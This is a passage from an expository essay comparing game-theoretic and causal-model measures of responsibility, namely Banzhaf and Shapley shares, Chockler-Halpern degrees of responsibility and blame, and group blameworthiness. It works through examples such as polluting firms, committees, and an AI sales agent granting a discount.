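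Under the weak form, member 1 is critical in the 11 sets that include at most two of the others (one set with none of them, four with one and six with two). Each of the others is critical only in the 3 sets that exclude member 1 and include exactly two of the remaining three. The total is 11 + 4 × 3 = 23, so member 1's share is 11/23 and each of the others has 3/23.

The weak form lets idle members into the sets, but the number of bystanders doesn't affect the shares. If the child with the twigs joins the list of participants, each walker's count doubles from two to four, and each walker's share remains 1/3.

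This index is the normalised Banzhaf measure, applied to a game whose players are the actions that people actually performed. That restriction makes it a measure of contribution to one event. On the day when the user says nothing, the user's request is not among the players, so the user has no share. On the day of the original discount, all three acted, and the shares of contribution equal the shares of power. Braham and van Hees do not treat shares of contribution as shares of responsibility. In their view, a senior officer who silently lets a junior's criminal order stand can be more responsible than the junior, even if their causal shares are equal.

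### The firms and the river

Three firms each dump a different toxin into a river, and each toxin is enough to kill all the fish. Each firm is critical only in the set that contains it alone, so each has a share of 1/3. Now Firm 1 buys Firm 3's business and dumps both toxins. The river contains the same toxins as before, but with only two players the index gives each firm 1/2. Braham and van Hees think this is wrong because Firm 1 now does what two firms did, so its share should be 2/3.

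To get that result, they split each firm's conduct into separate actions. They treat every action as a player in an "inner game", calculate each action's share, and add up the shares of each firm's actions. The three discharges get 1/3 each, so Firm 1 has 2/3 and Firm 2 has 1/3. The result is the same if the fish die only when all three toxins are present.

The method also works when firms dump different amounts of the same toxin. Suppose one litre is enough to kill the fish, and Firm 1 dumps two litres and Firm 2 half a litre. Braham and van Hees divide the discharges into half-litre units, four from Firm 1 and one from Firm 2. Any two units are enough to kill the fish, so each unit has an equal share, which gives Firm 1 4/5 and Firm 2 1/5.

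Firm 2 could neither have killed the fish with half a litre nor saved them by holding back, yet it has a positive share. Braham and van Hees defend this by considering what would have happened if Firm 1 had performed only some of its actions: if it had dumped only half a litre, Firm 2's half-litre would have been necessary. The political theorist Peter Morriss argued that people can clear themselves of blame by showing that they lacked the power to prevent an outcome, and Braham and van Hees reject that defence for Firm 2. But Firm 2's share depends entirely on splitting up Firm 1's conduct. If each firm is treated as a single player, Firm 1 is sufficient alone, Firm 2 is never critical, and Firm 2's share is 0. The operator's share of 1/5 in the discount example doesn't depend on splitting up anyone's conduct, although the operator also could neither produce nor prevent the discount alone.

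### The objection to additivity

Braham and van Hees reject the Shapley value, whose shares also add up to 1, because of its additivity axiom. Merging two causal structures creates a new one, in which different things may be necessary or sufficient. They see no reason why a person's contribution in the merged structure should be a function of their contributions in the two original ones. They use the same argument to defend their own index, which violates a related condition on voting games called the transfer axiom.

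The Shapley value doesn't require adding unrelated games, though the objection to doing so is a good one. Neyman proved in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (1989) that the axioms determine a game's value even if they apply only to games built by adding and subtracting its own subgames. A subgame describes what the players could do if some of them were left out. The earlier derivation of the operator's 1/6 had this form. The game in which D and O suffice is the discount game without the user, and the game in which D and U suffice is the discount game without the operator. The game that needs all three is the sum of those two minus the discount game. So the derivation uses only facts about this discount and what would have happened with fewer participants. But Neyman's theorem gives no causal meaning to the sum in which the full coalition is worth 2.

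The Shapley value can also be derived without additivity. *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (Pintér, 2015) gives a new proof of a theorem by the economist H. Peyton Young, which replaces additivity and the null player axiom with marginality. Marginality requires that a player who makes the same marginal contributions in two games have the same share in both. Only the Shapley value satisfies marginality, efficiency and equal treatment of interchangeable players. As a principle about causes, marginality is easier to accept than additivity because it compares two situations without combining them.

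The normalised Banzhaf measure violates marginality. Suppose a reseller can also ask for the discount, so that the developer's permission and any one of three requests are enough, and that all four parties contribute. The developer is critical in seven sets and each of the others in one, so the operator's share is 1/10. Now suppose the agent also grants the discount when the user and the reseller both request it, even if the developer refuses. The operator is still critical only in {D, O}, but the developer is now critical in five sets and the user and the reseller in three each, so the operator's share falls to 1/12. Its Shapley value is 1/12 in both versions. Braham and van Hees built their index from specific contributions, but here the operator's share changes even though its specific contributions stay the same.

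### Felsenthal and Machover's reply

Felsenthal and Machover wrote their note in response to a draft of *Degrees of Causation*. They accepted the NESS test and the idea of counting, but objected to dividing by the total. In their view, a contribution is an absolute quantity, and one can calculate a share from it afterwards.

When all three members of a committee vote yes, each has a share of 1/3 by symmetry, whether the committee decides by majority or requires unanimity. The Shapley value is also 1/3 in both cases. But under a unanimity rule any one voter could have stopped the proposal, while under majority rule no single voter could. Felsenthal and Machover think each voter clearly contributed more under the unanimity rule, and no set of shares that adds up to 1 can reflect this.

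They also object that the counts overlap. In the discount example, {D, O} counts once for the developer and once for the operator, so the total of 5 comes from only three sets. Dividing by 5 treats overlapping counts as if they were separate parts of a whole.

Their main example is a shareholder vote. The shareholders have 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes, a proposal needs 11, and all of them vote for it. The largest holder has a veto, so it is critical in all 33 winning coalitions. The second holder is critical in 31 and each small holder in one, which gives the largest holder a share of 33/69, about 0.478. Now suppose the largest holder buys one small holder's vote and everyone again supports the proposal. With 7, 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes, there are 17 winning coalitions. The largest holder is critical in all 17, the second in 15 and each of the four remaining small holders in one. The largest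 holder's share falls to 17/36, about 0.472, although it cast one more vote than before. Similarly, if polluters split a fine by these shares, the worst polluter could take over a smaller one, dump both firms' toxin and pay a smaller part of the fine.

Normalised measures had misled people about power in the same way. Felsenthal and Machover note that when Spain and Portugal joined the European Community in 1986, all ten existing members lost voting power in the Council of Ministers, but Ireland's normalised Banzhaf measure rose because Ireland lost less than most of the others.

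For an absolute measure they turned to James Coleman's *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), which distinguishes a member's power to prevent action from its power to initiate action. The power to prevent is the probability that the member is critical, given that the proposal passes. If all combinations of votes are equally likely, this is the number of winning coalitions in which the member is critical, divided by the number of winning coalitions. Each voter's power to prevent is 2/4 = 1/2 under majority rule and 1/1 = 1 under unanimity. In the shareholder vote, the largest holder's power to prevent is 1 both before and after the purchase.

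The discount example has three winning coalitions. The developer is critical in all of them, and the operator and the user in one each, so their powers to prevent are 1, 1/3 and 1/3. The operator's 1/3 means that one of the three combinations of contributions that produce the discount would fail if the operator withdrew. The power to initiate is the probability of being critical given that the discount fails, which is 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 for the three parties respectively. The discount goes through in three of the eight combinations and fails in five, so the developer's Banzhaf measure, which combines the two powers, is 3/8 × 1 + 5/8 × 3/5 = 3/4. Felsenthal and Machover leave out the power to initiate because the outcome has already occurred, so only the power to prevent it matters.

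They then had to decide how to treat people who voted no. One method treats a no vote as an act like any other, so it also considers coalitions in which those people vote yes. A second treats a no vote as the absence of action and considers only coalitions of the actual yes voters. On the day when the user says nothing, the first method gives the operator 1/3, although the discount depended entirely on the operator's prompt, and the second gives it 1. Felsenthal and Machover came to prefer the second method, on the principle that nobody who was critical in the actual vote should have a lower number than somebody who was not. The first method violates this principle in one of their examples, where it gives 9/17 to a voter who made no difference to any subset of the actual yes votes and only 5/17 to each of two voters whose support was essential.

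They accept that an authority may need shares to divide a fixed fine. The odd results then come from the task, which in their words is to "fit a square peg into a round hole".

### How well the share survives

Braham and van Hees can answer the example of the bought vote, because the buyer's share falls to 17/36 only if its seven votes are one action. Their inner game adds the bought vote's share to the buyer's, as they did for the purchase of Firm 3's business, so the buyer's share rises from 33/69 to 34/69. For polluters dumping different amounts of one toxin, they would divide everything into equal units. The largest firm's share would then rise from 6/16 to 7/16, so the takeover would increase its fine. The Shapley value of the largest holder also rises, from 11/21 to 8/15, without any inner game. *Postulates and Paradoxes of Relative Voting Power* reports that the Shapley value is immune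 to such paradoxes in general.

The inner game has a drawback, however, because Braham and van Hees assume that there is exactly one appropriate way to split conduct into actions. If votes are divisible like litres of toxin, each voter's share in a unanimous decision is its share of the votes. Of the four jurisdictions with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes, the smallest, which is powerless, would then have a share of 2/29. If each jurisdiction's vote is a single action, the smallest jurisdiction's share is 0. Braham and van Hees treat a block of 35 votes as one action and two litres of toxin as several, which is reasonable, but the distinction doesn't come from the NESS test.

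Splitting actions does not help with the committees of three, because each voter performs only one action. The difference that Felsenthal and Machover describe is causal, since the outcome depended on each vote under unanimity but not under majority rule. It would therefore not be enough for Braham and van Hees to say that the extra weight of a vote under unanimity belongs to responsibility, which in their view need not add up to a fixed total. They also say that contributions must add up to 1 so that we can compare people, but we can compare Smith's height with Jones's without making their heights add up to a fixed total.

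Felsenthal and Machover are right that a share leaves out part of a causal contribution. The power to prevent leaves out a different part.

| Case, with everyone contributing | Normalised Banzhaf share | Power to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Three voters, all needed | 1/3 each | 1 each |
| Three voters, any two enough | 1/3 each | 1/2 each |
| Three firms, any one enough | 1/3 each | 1/7 each |
| The discount (D, O, U) | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 1, 1/3, 1/3 |

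Each of the three firms dumped enough toxin to kill every fish in the river. All seven sets with at least one firm in them are therefore sufficient, and each firm is critical only in the set where it acts alone. This gives each firm a power to prevent of only 1/7, and with ten such firms it would be 1/1023. Felsenthal and Machover limited their formal proposal to votes, but a voting rule under which a single yes is enough produces the same numbers. It is fair to say that each of ten such firms could have done little to save the fish, but it is much less plausible that each contributed almost nothing to killing them.

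## The view that causal models should supply the degree of responsibility

If ten firms each dump enough toxin to kill every fish in a river, 1/10 seems a more sensible number for each firm than 1/1023. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, a measure built on causal models, gives 1/10. One firm's discharge would decide whether the fish live only if the other nine firms didn't dump their toxin. The measure counts those nine changes, adds one, and divides one by the total. It is based on the definition of causation that Halpern had developed with Judea Pearl.

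### Actual causes

The Halpern-Pearl definition concerns actual causes, the causes of one particular event. In the version that Chockler and Halpern used, an action is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The action and the outcome both occurred.
- There is a contingency, a setting of some of the other variables, under which the outcome depends on the action. Without the action the outcome does not occur. With the action it does, even if any of the variables outside the contingency go back to the values they actually had.
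- The cause contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a match and sneezing is not a cause of a forest fire, because dropping the match is enough to meet the second condition.

The contingency can be empty, so every but-for cause, such as the developer's permission, is an actual cause. Each of the two requests is also an actual cause, under the contingency that the other is missing.

The clause about actual values deals with preemption. If a model records only the two throws and whether the bottle shatters, Billy's late throw counts as a cause along with Suzy's, as it did under the NESS test. A better model adds variables for whether each rock hits the bottle, and Billy's hits only if Suzy's does not. Under the contingency that Suzy does not throw, whether the bottle shatters depends on Billy's throw. But Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle, and if that variable is reset to its actual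 value, the bottle stays whole even though he throws. His throw therefore fails the second condition, while Suzy's meets it.

### The degree of responsibility

An action that was not an actual cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. For an actual cause, the degree is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the action.

Chockler and Halpern's main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters must switch before any one vote is critical, so the degree is 1/6. At 1001–0, 500 must switch and the degree is 1/501. People who voted for the loser have a degree of 0.

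These numbers are not shares of a fixed total, since they add up to 6 in the first election, 11/6 in the second and almost exactly 2 in the third. In the discount example, the developer has a degree of 1 and the operator and the user have 1/2 each, for a total of 2. On the day when the user says nothing, the discount depends on the system prompt as well as the permission, so the developer and the operator each have 1 and the user has 0. The analyst does not have to remove the user from the game to get this result, because the calculation starts from what actually happened.

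The degree also distinguishes the two committees that Felsenthal and Machover used to argue against normalised shares. When all three members vote yes, each has a degree of 1 under a unanimity rule and 1/2 under majority rule. Their measure, the power to prevent, gives the same values there but differs elsewhere, because it counts coalitions, while the degree measures how far the actual vote is from one in which the member is decisive. With ten firms, the degree is far higher than the power to prevent. In the 1001–0 election it is far lower, 1/501 against about 1/40, because the unanimous vote is far from the threshold, while many of the possible winning coalitions are close to it.

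Preemption also affects the degree of responsibility. If both rocks hit the bottle at once, Suzy and Billy each have a degree of 1/2. If Suzy's rock hits first, Billy's degree is 0. Suzy's is 1 if the analyst may consider a case in which she does not throw, Billy does, and his rock still misses. Chockler and Halpern point out that this case may be unreasonable, since Billy's aim is perfect. If it is excluded, the nearest case in which Suzy's throw determines whether the bottle breaks is one where Billy does not throw, so her degree is 1/2.

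A sales agent could produce the same pattern. Suppose it approves the discount as soon as it reads the system prompt, and would have acted on the user's request only if the prompt had not mentioned a discount. In a model that records which request took effect, the user's degree of responsibility is 0. The value function does not record the order, so the user's Shapley value is still 1/6.

Despite its name, the degree of responsibility measures causation, not moral fault. Chockler and Halpern write that "degree of criticality" might have been a better term. A child who pulls a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death. An operator who left an old promotion in the system prompt by mistake has the same degree as one who knowingly broke the price policy.

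### The degree of blame

The degree of blame, which takes account of what a person believed, is the expected degree of responsibility, averaged over the situations that the person considered possible before acting:

degree of blame = Σ Pr(s) × (degree of responsibility in s)

Ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One has a live bullet, the others have blanks, and nobody knows who has the live one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. But each thought there was a one in ten chance that he had the live bullet, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If a marksman with a blank had wrongly been certain that he had the live bullet, his degree of blame would be 1 and his degree of responsibility still 0. The child with the gun may have a degree of blame of 0, because he did not think that pulling the trigger could kill anyone.

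Now take a user who knows that the developer's default permits the discount and thinks it an even chance that the operator has already asked for it in the system prompt. If the operator has asked, the user's degree of responsibility will be 1/2. If not, it will be 1. The user's degree of blame is therefore

1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4

A user who also thought there was only a 50% chance that the default permits the discount would have half as much, 3/8, because the request achieves nothing without permission.

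The result depends on whose beliefs the analyst uses and when those beliefs are held. If the user later learns that the operator had asked, the expected degree falls to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern show how much hindsight can matter with the example of a farmer, Joe, whose insecticide raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 percent. A cold costs Glenn $300, so before anyone is ill the spraying costs him $30 on average. Once he has caught a cold, there is a one in three chance that the spraying made the difference, so Joe's degree of blame is 1/3, which suggests damages of $100. Legal theories have used what a person believed beforehand, should have believed, or believes after the event, and the formula accepts any of these.

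### Blameworthiness

The degree of blame still leaves out what it would have cost to act differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, added this with a measure that compares the action with its alternatives. For an action a and an alternative a′, let

δ(a, a′) = max(0, Pr(outcome if a) − Pr(outcome if a′))

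This is how much likelier the action made the outcome, by the probabilities the analyst assigns to the person. If c(a) is the expected cost of an action, the blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is

δ(a, a′) × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N

and the blameworthiness of a is the highest value that any alternative gives. N is a number larger than the cost of any alternative. The larger it is, the less the cost matters.

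The cost term handles cases like Bob's. Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Tom was certain to die if Bob did nothing and certain to live if Bob sacrificed himself, so δ is 1, the highest possible value. Yet few people would blame Bob. If his life counts as a cost of 99 and N is 100, his blameworthiness is 0.01.

If the user thinks there is an even chance that the operator has already asked, the user's asking raises the probability of the discount from 1/2 to 1. If holding back costs nothing, the user's blameworthiness is 1/2, while the degree of blame is 3/4. The difference comes from the case in which the operator has already asked. The user's request in that case counts as half critical in the degree of blame, but it adds nothing to blameworthiness because holding back would not have stopped the discount.

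The developer's blameworthiness depends on N, which sets how much cost reduces blame. Suppose the developer expects someone to ask for a forbidden discount with probability 0.9 and had two alternatives. Removing the model's ability to set prices would have prevented every such discount at a cost of 80, and a free filter would have stopped half of them. With N = 100, the first alternative gives 0.9 × 20/100 = 0.18 and the second gives 0.45, so the developer's blameworthiness is 0.45, the larger of the two. With N = 1,000, the first gives 0.9 × 920/1,000, or about 0.83, which nearly doubles the developer's blameworthiness although nothing about the developer has changed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that how far cost should reduce blame is somewhat subjective.

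They would also sometimes use the beliefs a person should have had instead of the person's own probabilities. They would do this for a driver who has had several beers and sincerely believes that an accident is unlikely, or for a lazy doctor who has not read a drug's warning. An operator who never read the price policy or tested its system prompt could be judged in the same way.

The hardest cases for the formula are ones where somebody else would have brought about the outcome anyway. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined that Jones poisons Smith while Black stands by, ready to make Jones kill Smith if Jones does not choose to. If Jones is certain that Black would succeed, the formula sets his blameworthiness for the death at 0, even though he caused it and meant to. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable. They compare Jones to someone who votes for a candidate whom the army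 would install whatever the result, and they add that nobody can really be certain of such a thing. A score of 0 is easier to accept for the voter than for Jones. They also reply that blameworthiness is only one ingredient of moral responsibility, along with causation and intention, and Jones's poisoning of Smith satisfies their definitions of both.

Intention can also reduce responsibility without changing the blameworthiness figure. If the costs are equal, the formula makes someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one fully blameworthy for that one death, even though they aimed to save the five. A similar difficulty arises when fishermen each expect the others to overfish. Each has little blameworthiness for the collapse of the stock, while the group has close to 1, and the formula does not divide the group's blame among its members.

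### One route or many

The degree of responsibility depends only on the nearest case in which an action is critical. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, object that this ignores how many such cases there are.

In their example, player 1 chooses between two versions of a coin game. In the first, players 2 and 3 each pick a side of a coin without seeing the other's choice. In the second, chance picks a side, and player 3 sees it before picking. The aim is to avoid a mismatch. No player can guarantee this alone, but player 3 can do so together with either of the others. A measure based only on the smallest successful group gives each player 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both groups and players 1 and 2 to one each. Baier and colleagues instead use the Shapley value, which takes every coalition into account and gives 1/6 each to players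 1 and 2 and 2/3 to player 3.

The same thing can happen with the discount. Suppose the agent grants it if either the operator's system prompt orders it, or the developer's default permits it and the user asks for it. Suppose also that all three parties contribute. Preventing the discount would require the operator and at least one of the other two to hold back, so each party has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The operator's Shapley value is 2/3, and the others have 1/6 each. Only the operator can produce the discount alone, so the three equal degrees don't seem to fully describe the parties' causal roles.

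Baier and colleagues first decide which groups count as responsible, and they do this in three ways:

- A group has forward responsibility if it could guarantee that the outcome never happens, whatever the others do.
- It has strategic backward responsibility for an actual event if, at some point in the course of that event, it could have guaranteed a different outcome given what it knew.
- It has causal backward responsibility if a different choice by the group would have prevented the outcome while the others kept to their actual strategies.

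In each case, such a group counts as responsible only if no smaller group within it would have been enough. A coalition is then worth 1 if it contains a responsible group and 0 otherwise, and the Shapley value of this game divides the responsibility among individuals.

On the day when the user says nothing, these definitions give different results for the original discount rule, assuming that no party sees what the others do. There would have been no discount if either the developer or the operator had acted differently, so their causal values are 1/2 each and the user's is 0. But the operator did not know that the user would stay silent, and needed the user's cooperation to guarantee that there was no discount. The strategic values are therefore 2/3 for the developer and 1/6 each for the operator and the user. Similarly, each marksman has a strategic value of 1/10, but the one with the live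 bullet has a causal value of 1.

A defender of the degree can reply that it allows comparisons across cases. Baier and colleagues say that the degree is designed for such comparisons and that their own value is not. Their value ranks the players within one game, and the players' values normally add up to 1 in every game. In the committee of three, it is therefore the same under both voting rules, while the degree changes. The degree also has a plain meaning outside any particular game. Engineers use it to check computer systems, where a component with a degree of 1/3 for the system's correct behaviour is one of at least three things that must fail together before that behaviour changes. Exact degrees are hard to compute, and *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes searching only for causes whose degree is above a chosen threshold to handle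 real systems.

Chockler and Halpern knew that their measure doesn't distinguish a sole decisive voter from one of many. A sole voter who wins an election 1–0 has a degree of responsibility of 1, and so does each of the hundred voters who win one 100–99, although the hundred may well feel that they share the responsibility. To separate the two cases, Halpern had begun work with the economist Itzhak Gilboa on a definition that uses the Shapley value. If the hundred supporters are the players and the result needs all of them, each has a Shapley value of 1/100, while the sole voter has a value of 1. The degree of responsibility is 1 in both elections because the result depended on each winning vote, whereas the Shapley value falls as more voters are in that position.

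Chockler and Halpern suggest repairing the degree of responsibility itself by weighting the variables. In their example, two people dump 900 and 100 pounds of garbage on a porch that can bear 999 pounds. They give both people a degree of 1/2 and expect weights to correct this. But the porch would have held if either person had dumped nothing, so by Chockler and Halpern's own definition both people have a degree of 1, with or without weights. The weights give the intended result, 0.9 and 0.1, only if each load alone would have broken the porch.

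Halpern later considered counting the changes that make an action critical. Suppose one voter controls 8 votes and another 3, both may split their votes, and all 11 go to the winner. The smaller voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2, and it would still be 1/2 if the smaller voter had one vote and the larger had 1,000. But the smaller voter is critical in only three of the eight ways the larger voter could have voted differently, which suggests a degree of 3/8. This brings the measure closer to Banzhaf's, which counts critical cases.

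*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) proposes a family of measures that take account of how many causes a party figures in. They also prevent a party from lowering its own degree of responsibility by adding actions that would all have to change for the outcome to change. Without this protection, an operator could cut its degree from 1/2 to 1/4 by repeating its instruction on three lines of the system prompt.

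### Which variables and contingencies count

Every number so far has depended on a model, and small changes to a model can turn a cause into a non-cause. Adding two variables to the rock-throwing story did this to Billy's throw. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) shows that such reversals can continue indefinitely, by constructing a sequence of ever larger models in which the same event alternates between being a cause and not being one. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) suggests that if a verdict stops changing as an analyst adds variables, the analyst has a strong reason to regard the model as detailed enough.

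The degree of responsibility also depends on which contingencies are allowed, and Halpern and Pearl have changed their rules for this. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, explain the first change with a prisoner who dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and fires his own. A loads the gun, B does not shoot, and C kills the prisoner. Under the original definition, A's loading was a cause because the death would have depended on it if B had shot and C had not. That takes two changes, so A's degree of responsibility is 1/3. The updated definition of 2005 requires that the outcome still occur when the analyst makes only some of the changes. If the only change is that C does not shoot, the prisoner lives, so A's degree falls to 0.

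Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, went further and allowed a contingency only to hold variables at their actual values. The analyst may no longer suppose that the user did not ask, so the system prompt by itself is not a cause of the discount. The two requests together are a cause, and each is part of it. Preventing the discount through the requests still requires changing both, so a degree based on the number of changes remains 1/2. The developer's degree is also unchanged, since all three versions of the definition accept every but-for cause.

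For Suzy, however, the 2015 definition relies on the case that Chockler and Halpern thought might be unreasonable, in which Billy throws and his rock misses even though Suzy's is not in the way. Baier and colleagues object that no one decided that Billy's rock would miss. They hold Suzy and Billy equally responsible, and compare them to two assassins who shoot the same person at the same moment, unaware of each other. Most people would agree that the assassins are equally guilty, but the extra variables are there to answer the separate question of whose bullet killed the victim.

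These differences also matter outside contrived stories. Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated a card game, Goofspiel, and tested whether definitions of cause properly accounted for how each player's choices depended on earlier events. In games with twelve actions, the 2015 definition usually failed their test for at least two of the actions. Correcting this and a related fault changed the players' degrees of responsibility. The maximum total change ranged from 50 to 112 percent, depending on the method used to calculate the degree.

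Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock responded to the problem of contingencies by adding normality to the model. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, and a bodyguard puts an antidote in it as a precaution. The man survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote. This has the same structure as a forest fire that either lightning or a match is enough to start, so any definition that uses only the equations must treat the antidote like the match, as a cause with degree of responsibility 1/2. An extended model also ranks situations by how normal they are, and allows only contingencies that lead to a situation at least as normal as the actual one. Poisoning coffee is abnormal, so the contingency that would make the antidote critical is excluded, and the antidote is not a cause. The ranking also distinguishes the doctor who was assigned to a patient and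 forgot to treat him from the 99 other doctors in the hospital who did not treat him either.

*Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) uses such rankings to explain why people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about causes. But Halpern admits that the rankings may give the modeller too much freedom, because a suitable ranking can make any causal claim false. In the discount example, the choice of ranking could change the developer's degree from 1 to 0. If an analyst regards permissive defaults as normal for sales models, and ranks every case with a stricter default below the actual one, the developer's permission is no longer a cause. If the analyst takes the seller's price policy as the norm, the permission is abnormal and the developer keeps its degree of 1.

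Halpern replies that norms are not a matter of taste. Research on how people judge causes finds that they rely on what is frequent, what is morally right and what people have agreed to do, and the law often sets the standard directly. For example, a seat belt that breaks in a crash counts as a cause of the death if it was weaker than the law required; otherwise, the circumstances of the crash are to blame. Judging a developer's default settings therefore depends on whether a law, a contract or an established practice specifies what they should have been.

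## The view that shares can divide blame within a group

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, start from the problem of fishermen who each have a blameworthiness close to 0 for overfishing, although the group is clearly to blame. In their version, a hundred fishermen live by a lake, and all the fish will die if ten or more of them overfish this year. All of them overfish, and the fish die. One fisherman's restraint would have saved the fish only if exactly nine others had overfished, and each fisherman thought that very unlikely. Judging the fishermen by the beliefs they should have had would not solve the problem, because they predicted exactly what happened.

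Friedenberg and Halpern use causal models to measure the blameworthiness of the whole group and of every smaller group within it. They then use the Shapley value to divide the whole group's blame among its members. Each member's share is a share of blame because the value function already measures blame.

### Measuring a group's blame

A group can usually act differently only if its members coordinate, so its blameworthiness depends on how hard it would have been for them to do so. A group of fishermen who overfish has little blame if no two of them speak the same language, but a lot if they could easily have agreed to fine anyone who overfished. Whether they wanted to coordinate doesn't matter, so lobbying politicians for a catch limit counts as an option even if they would never have paid for it.

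A complete model of how a hundred people might organise themselves would be hopelessly complicated. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore describe each attempt at coordination only by its cost and its result, which is a new set of probabilities for what happens. Sensors that monitor catches, for example, might make each fisherman less likely to overfish. Let E be the probabilities as they stood and E′ the probabilities after some attempt by group S. The group's blameworthiness is

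g(S) = max over E′ of δ(E, E′) × [N − max(c(S, E′) − c(S, E), 0)] / N

Here δ(E, E′) is the amount by which E′ makes the harm less likely, or 0 if it does not make it less likely. The cost c includes the attempt and the actions that follow from it, and N again sets how much cost reduces blame. The first maximum is taken over everything S could bring about at finite cost. A larger group never has less blame than a smaller group within it, because it could always leave the work to the smaller one.

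The probabilities can come from one member's beliefs or from society's view of what a reasonable person would have believed. Friedenberg and Halpern doubt it is clear what a group's beliefs would be.

### Dividing it

One proposal has three axioms for a member's degree of blameworthiness. Efficiency requires the members' degrees to add up to the blameworthiness of the whole group. Symmetry requires that a member's degree not depend on how the members are named. Strong monotonicity, a stronger form of marginality, requires that if a member adds at least as much to the blameworthiness of every group in one scenario as in another, that member's degree is at least as high in the first scenario.

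By Young's theorem, the Shapley value with g as the value function is the only rule that satisfies all three axioms. They do not include additivity, so Braham and van Hees's objection to merging causal structures does not apply.

If the hundred fishermen are all alike and the group's blameworthiness is 1, each fisherman's degree of blameworthiness is 1/100. That is still close to 0, but the degrees add up to the group's blameworthiness, whereas the individual scores added up to almost nothing.

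The method also changes the result for the discount. Suppose all three parties know what the others are doing, and N is 100. The developer could have blocked the discount at no cost. The operator and the user could have prevented it only by acting together, at a joint cost of 10. Any group that includes the developer then has a blameworthiness of 1, the operator and the user together have 0.9, and either of them alone has 0. The shares are 0.70 for the developer and 0.15 each for the operator and the user. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives the operator and the user 0 each, because each knew that the other was asking.

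Suppose instead that blocking the discount would have cost the developer 60. The developer's blameworthiness falls to 0.4, whether alone or with one of the others. The blameworthiness of all three together is 0.9, because their least costly option is for the operator and user to hold back. The developer's share falls to about 0.27, and the other two shares rise to about 0.32 each. The operator's share rises even though the operator did the same thing in both versions, because preventing the discount at a reasonable cost now depends more on the operator and the user.

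### The committee of seven

Friedenberg and Halpern use the example of a seven-member committee that needs four yes votes to pass a bill. Everyone agrees that the bill should pass, but members may gain from voting no, perhaps because their constituents dislike it. Five vote no and the bill fails.

Member 1, who voted no, believed that each of the other six had a 60 percent chance of voting yes. She also believed that if n members applied social pressure, at a cost of 100 each, everyone else's chance of voting yes would rise by 5n percentage points. Changing her own vote would have cost her another 2,000. Each of the other members in the table differs from her in one respect.

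| Member | Difference from member 1 | Group's blameworthiness | Member's own degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | changing her own vote costs 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | pressure adds only 3n points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 4 | pressure costs 150 per member | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| 5 | the others started at 40 percent | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| 6 | she voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Friedenberg and Halpern do not state N, but N = 5,000 reproduces the figures for members 1 and 2. If all seven apply pressure, each of the other six votes yes with probability 0.95. The chance that the bill passes despite member 1's no vote then rises from 0.544 to 0.998, a gain of 0.453. The pressure costs 700, so the group's blameworthiness is 0.453 × (5,000 − 700)/5,000 = 0.390.

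The best plan for the whole committee leaves member 1's vote unchanged, so the group's figure is the same for members 1 and 2. The cost of changing a vote matters in smaller coalitions, which cannot apply as much pressure. The best plan includes a changed vote only for coalitions of one or two members when the cost is 2,000, but for coalitions of up to four when it is 500. Member 2 therefore adds more to these coalitions, and her degree rises from 0.073 to 0.120. This seems right, since she could have helped at a lower cost.

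However, the total is still 0.390, so the increase in her degree lowers those of her six colleagues. Each falls from about 0.053 to 0.045, although nothing about the colleagues has changed.

Member 3 thinks that pressure works less well, which lowers the group's blame but raises her own. Friedenberg and Halpern explain that when a group has few effective options, a particular member's action can matter more.

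The six degrees in the table come from six calculations, each based on one member's beliefs and costs, so they do not add up to any group's blame. Using member 1's beliefs for everyone would make the shares add up. But before the vote she regarded her six colleagues as alike, so all six would get 0.053, including the two who voted yes. Dividing a single total therefore requires one set of beliefs for everyone, which makes it harder to judge each person by their own beliefs.

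### Two cars in the snow

Chunyan Mu and Muhammad Najib divide responsibility for a crash in a similar way in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*. In their example, two autonomous cars approach a junction on a snowy road. Braking would fail to stop car A with probability 0.2 and car B with probability 0.6. Neither car brakes, and they crash.

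Mu and Najib calculate a coalition's value by keeping its members' actual actions fixed and assuming that everyone else acts to make the crash as unlikely as possible.

| Coalition | What happens | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | neither car brakes | 1 |
| {A} | only B brakes | 0.6 |
| {B} | only A brakes | 0.2 |
| none | both brake | 0.12 |

The Shapley values are

A: 1/2 × (0.6 − 0.12) + 1/2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

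B: 1/2 × (0.2 − 0.12) + 1/2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

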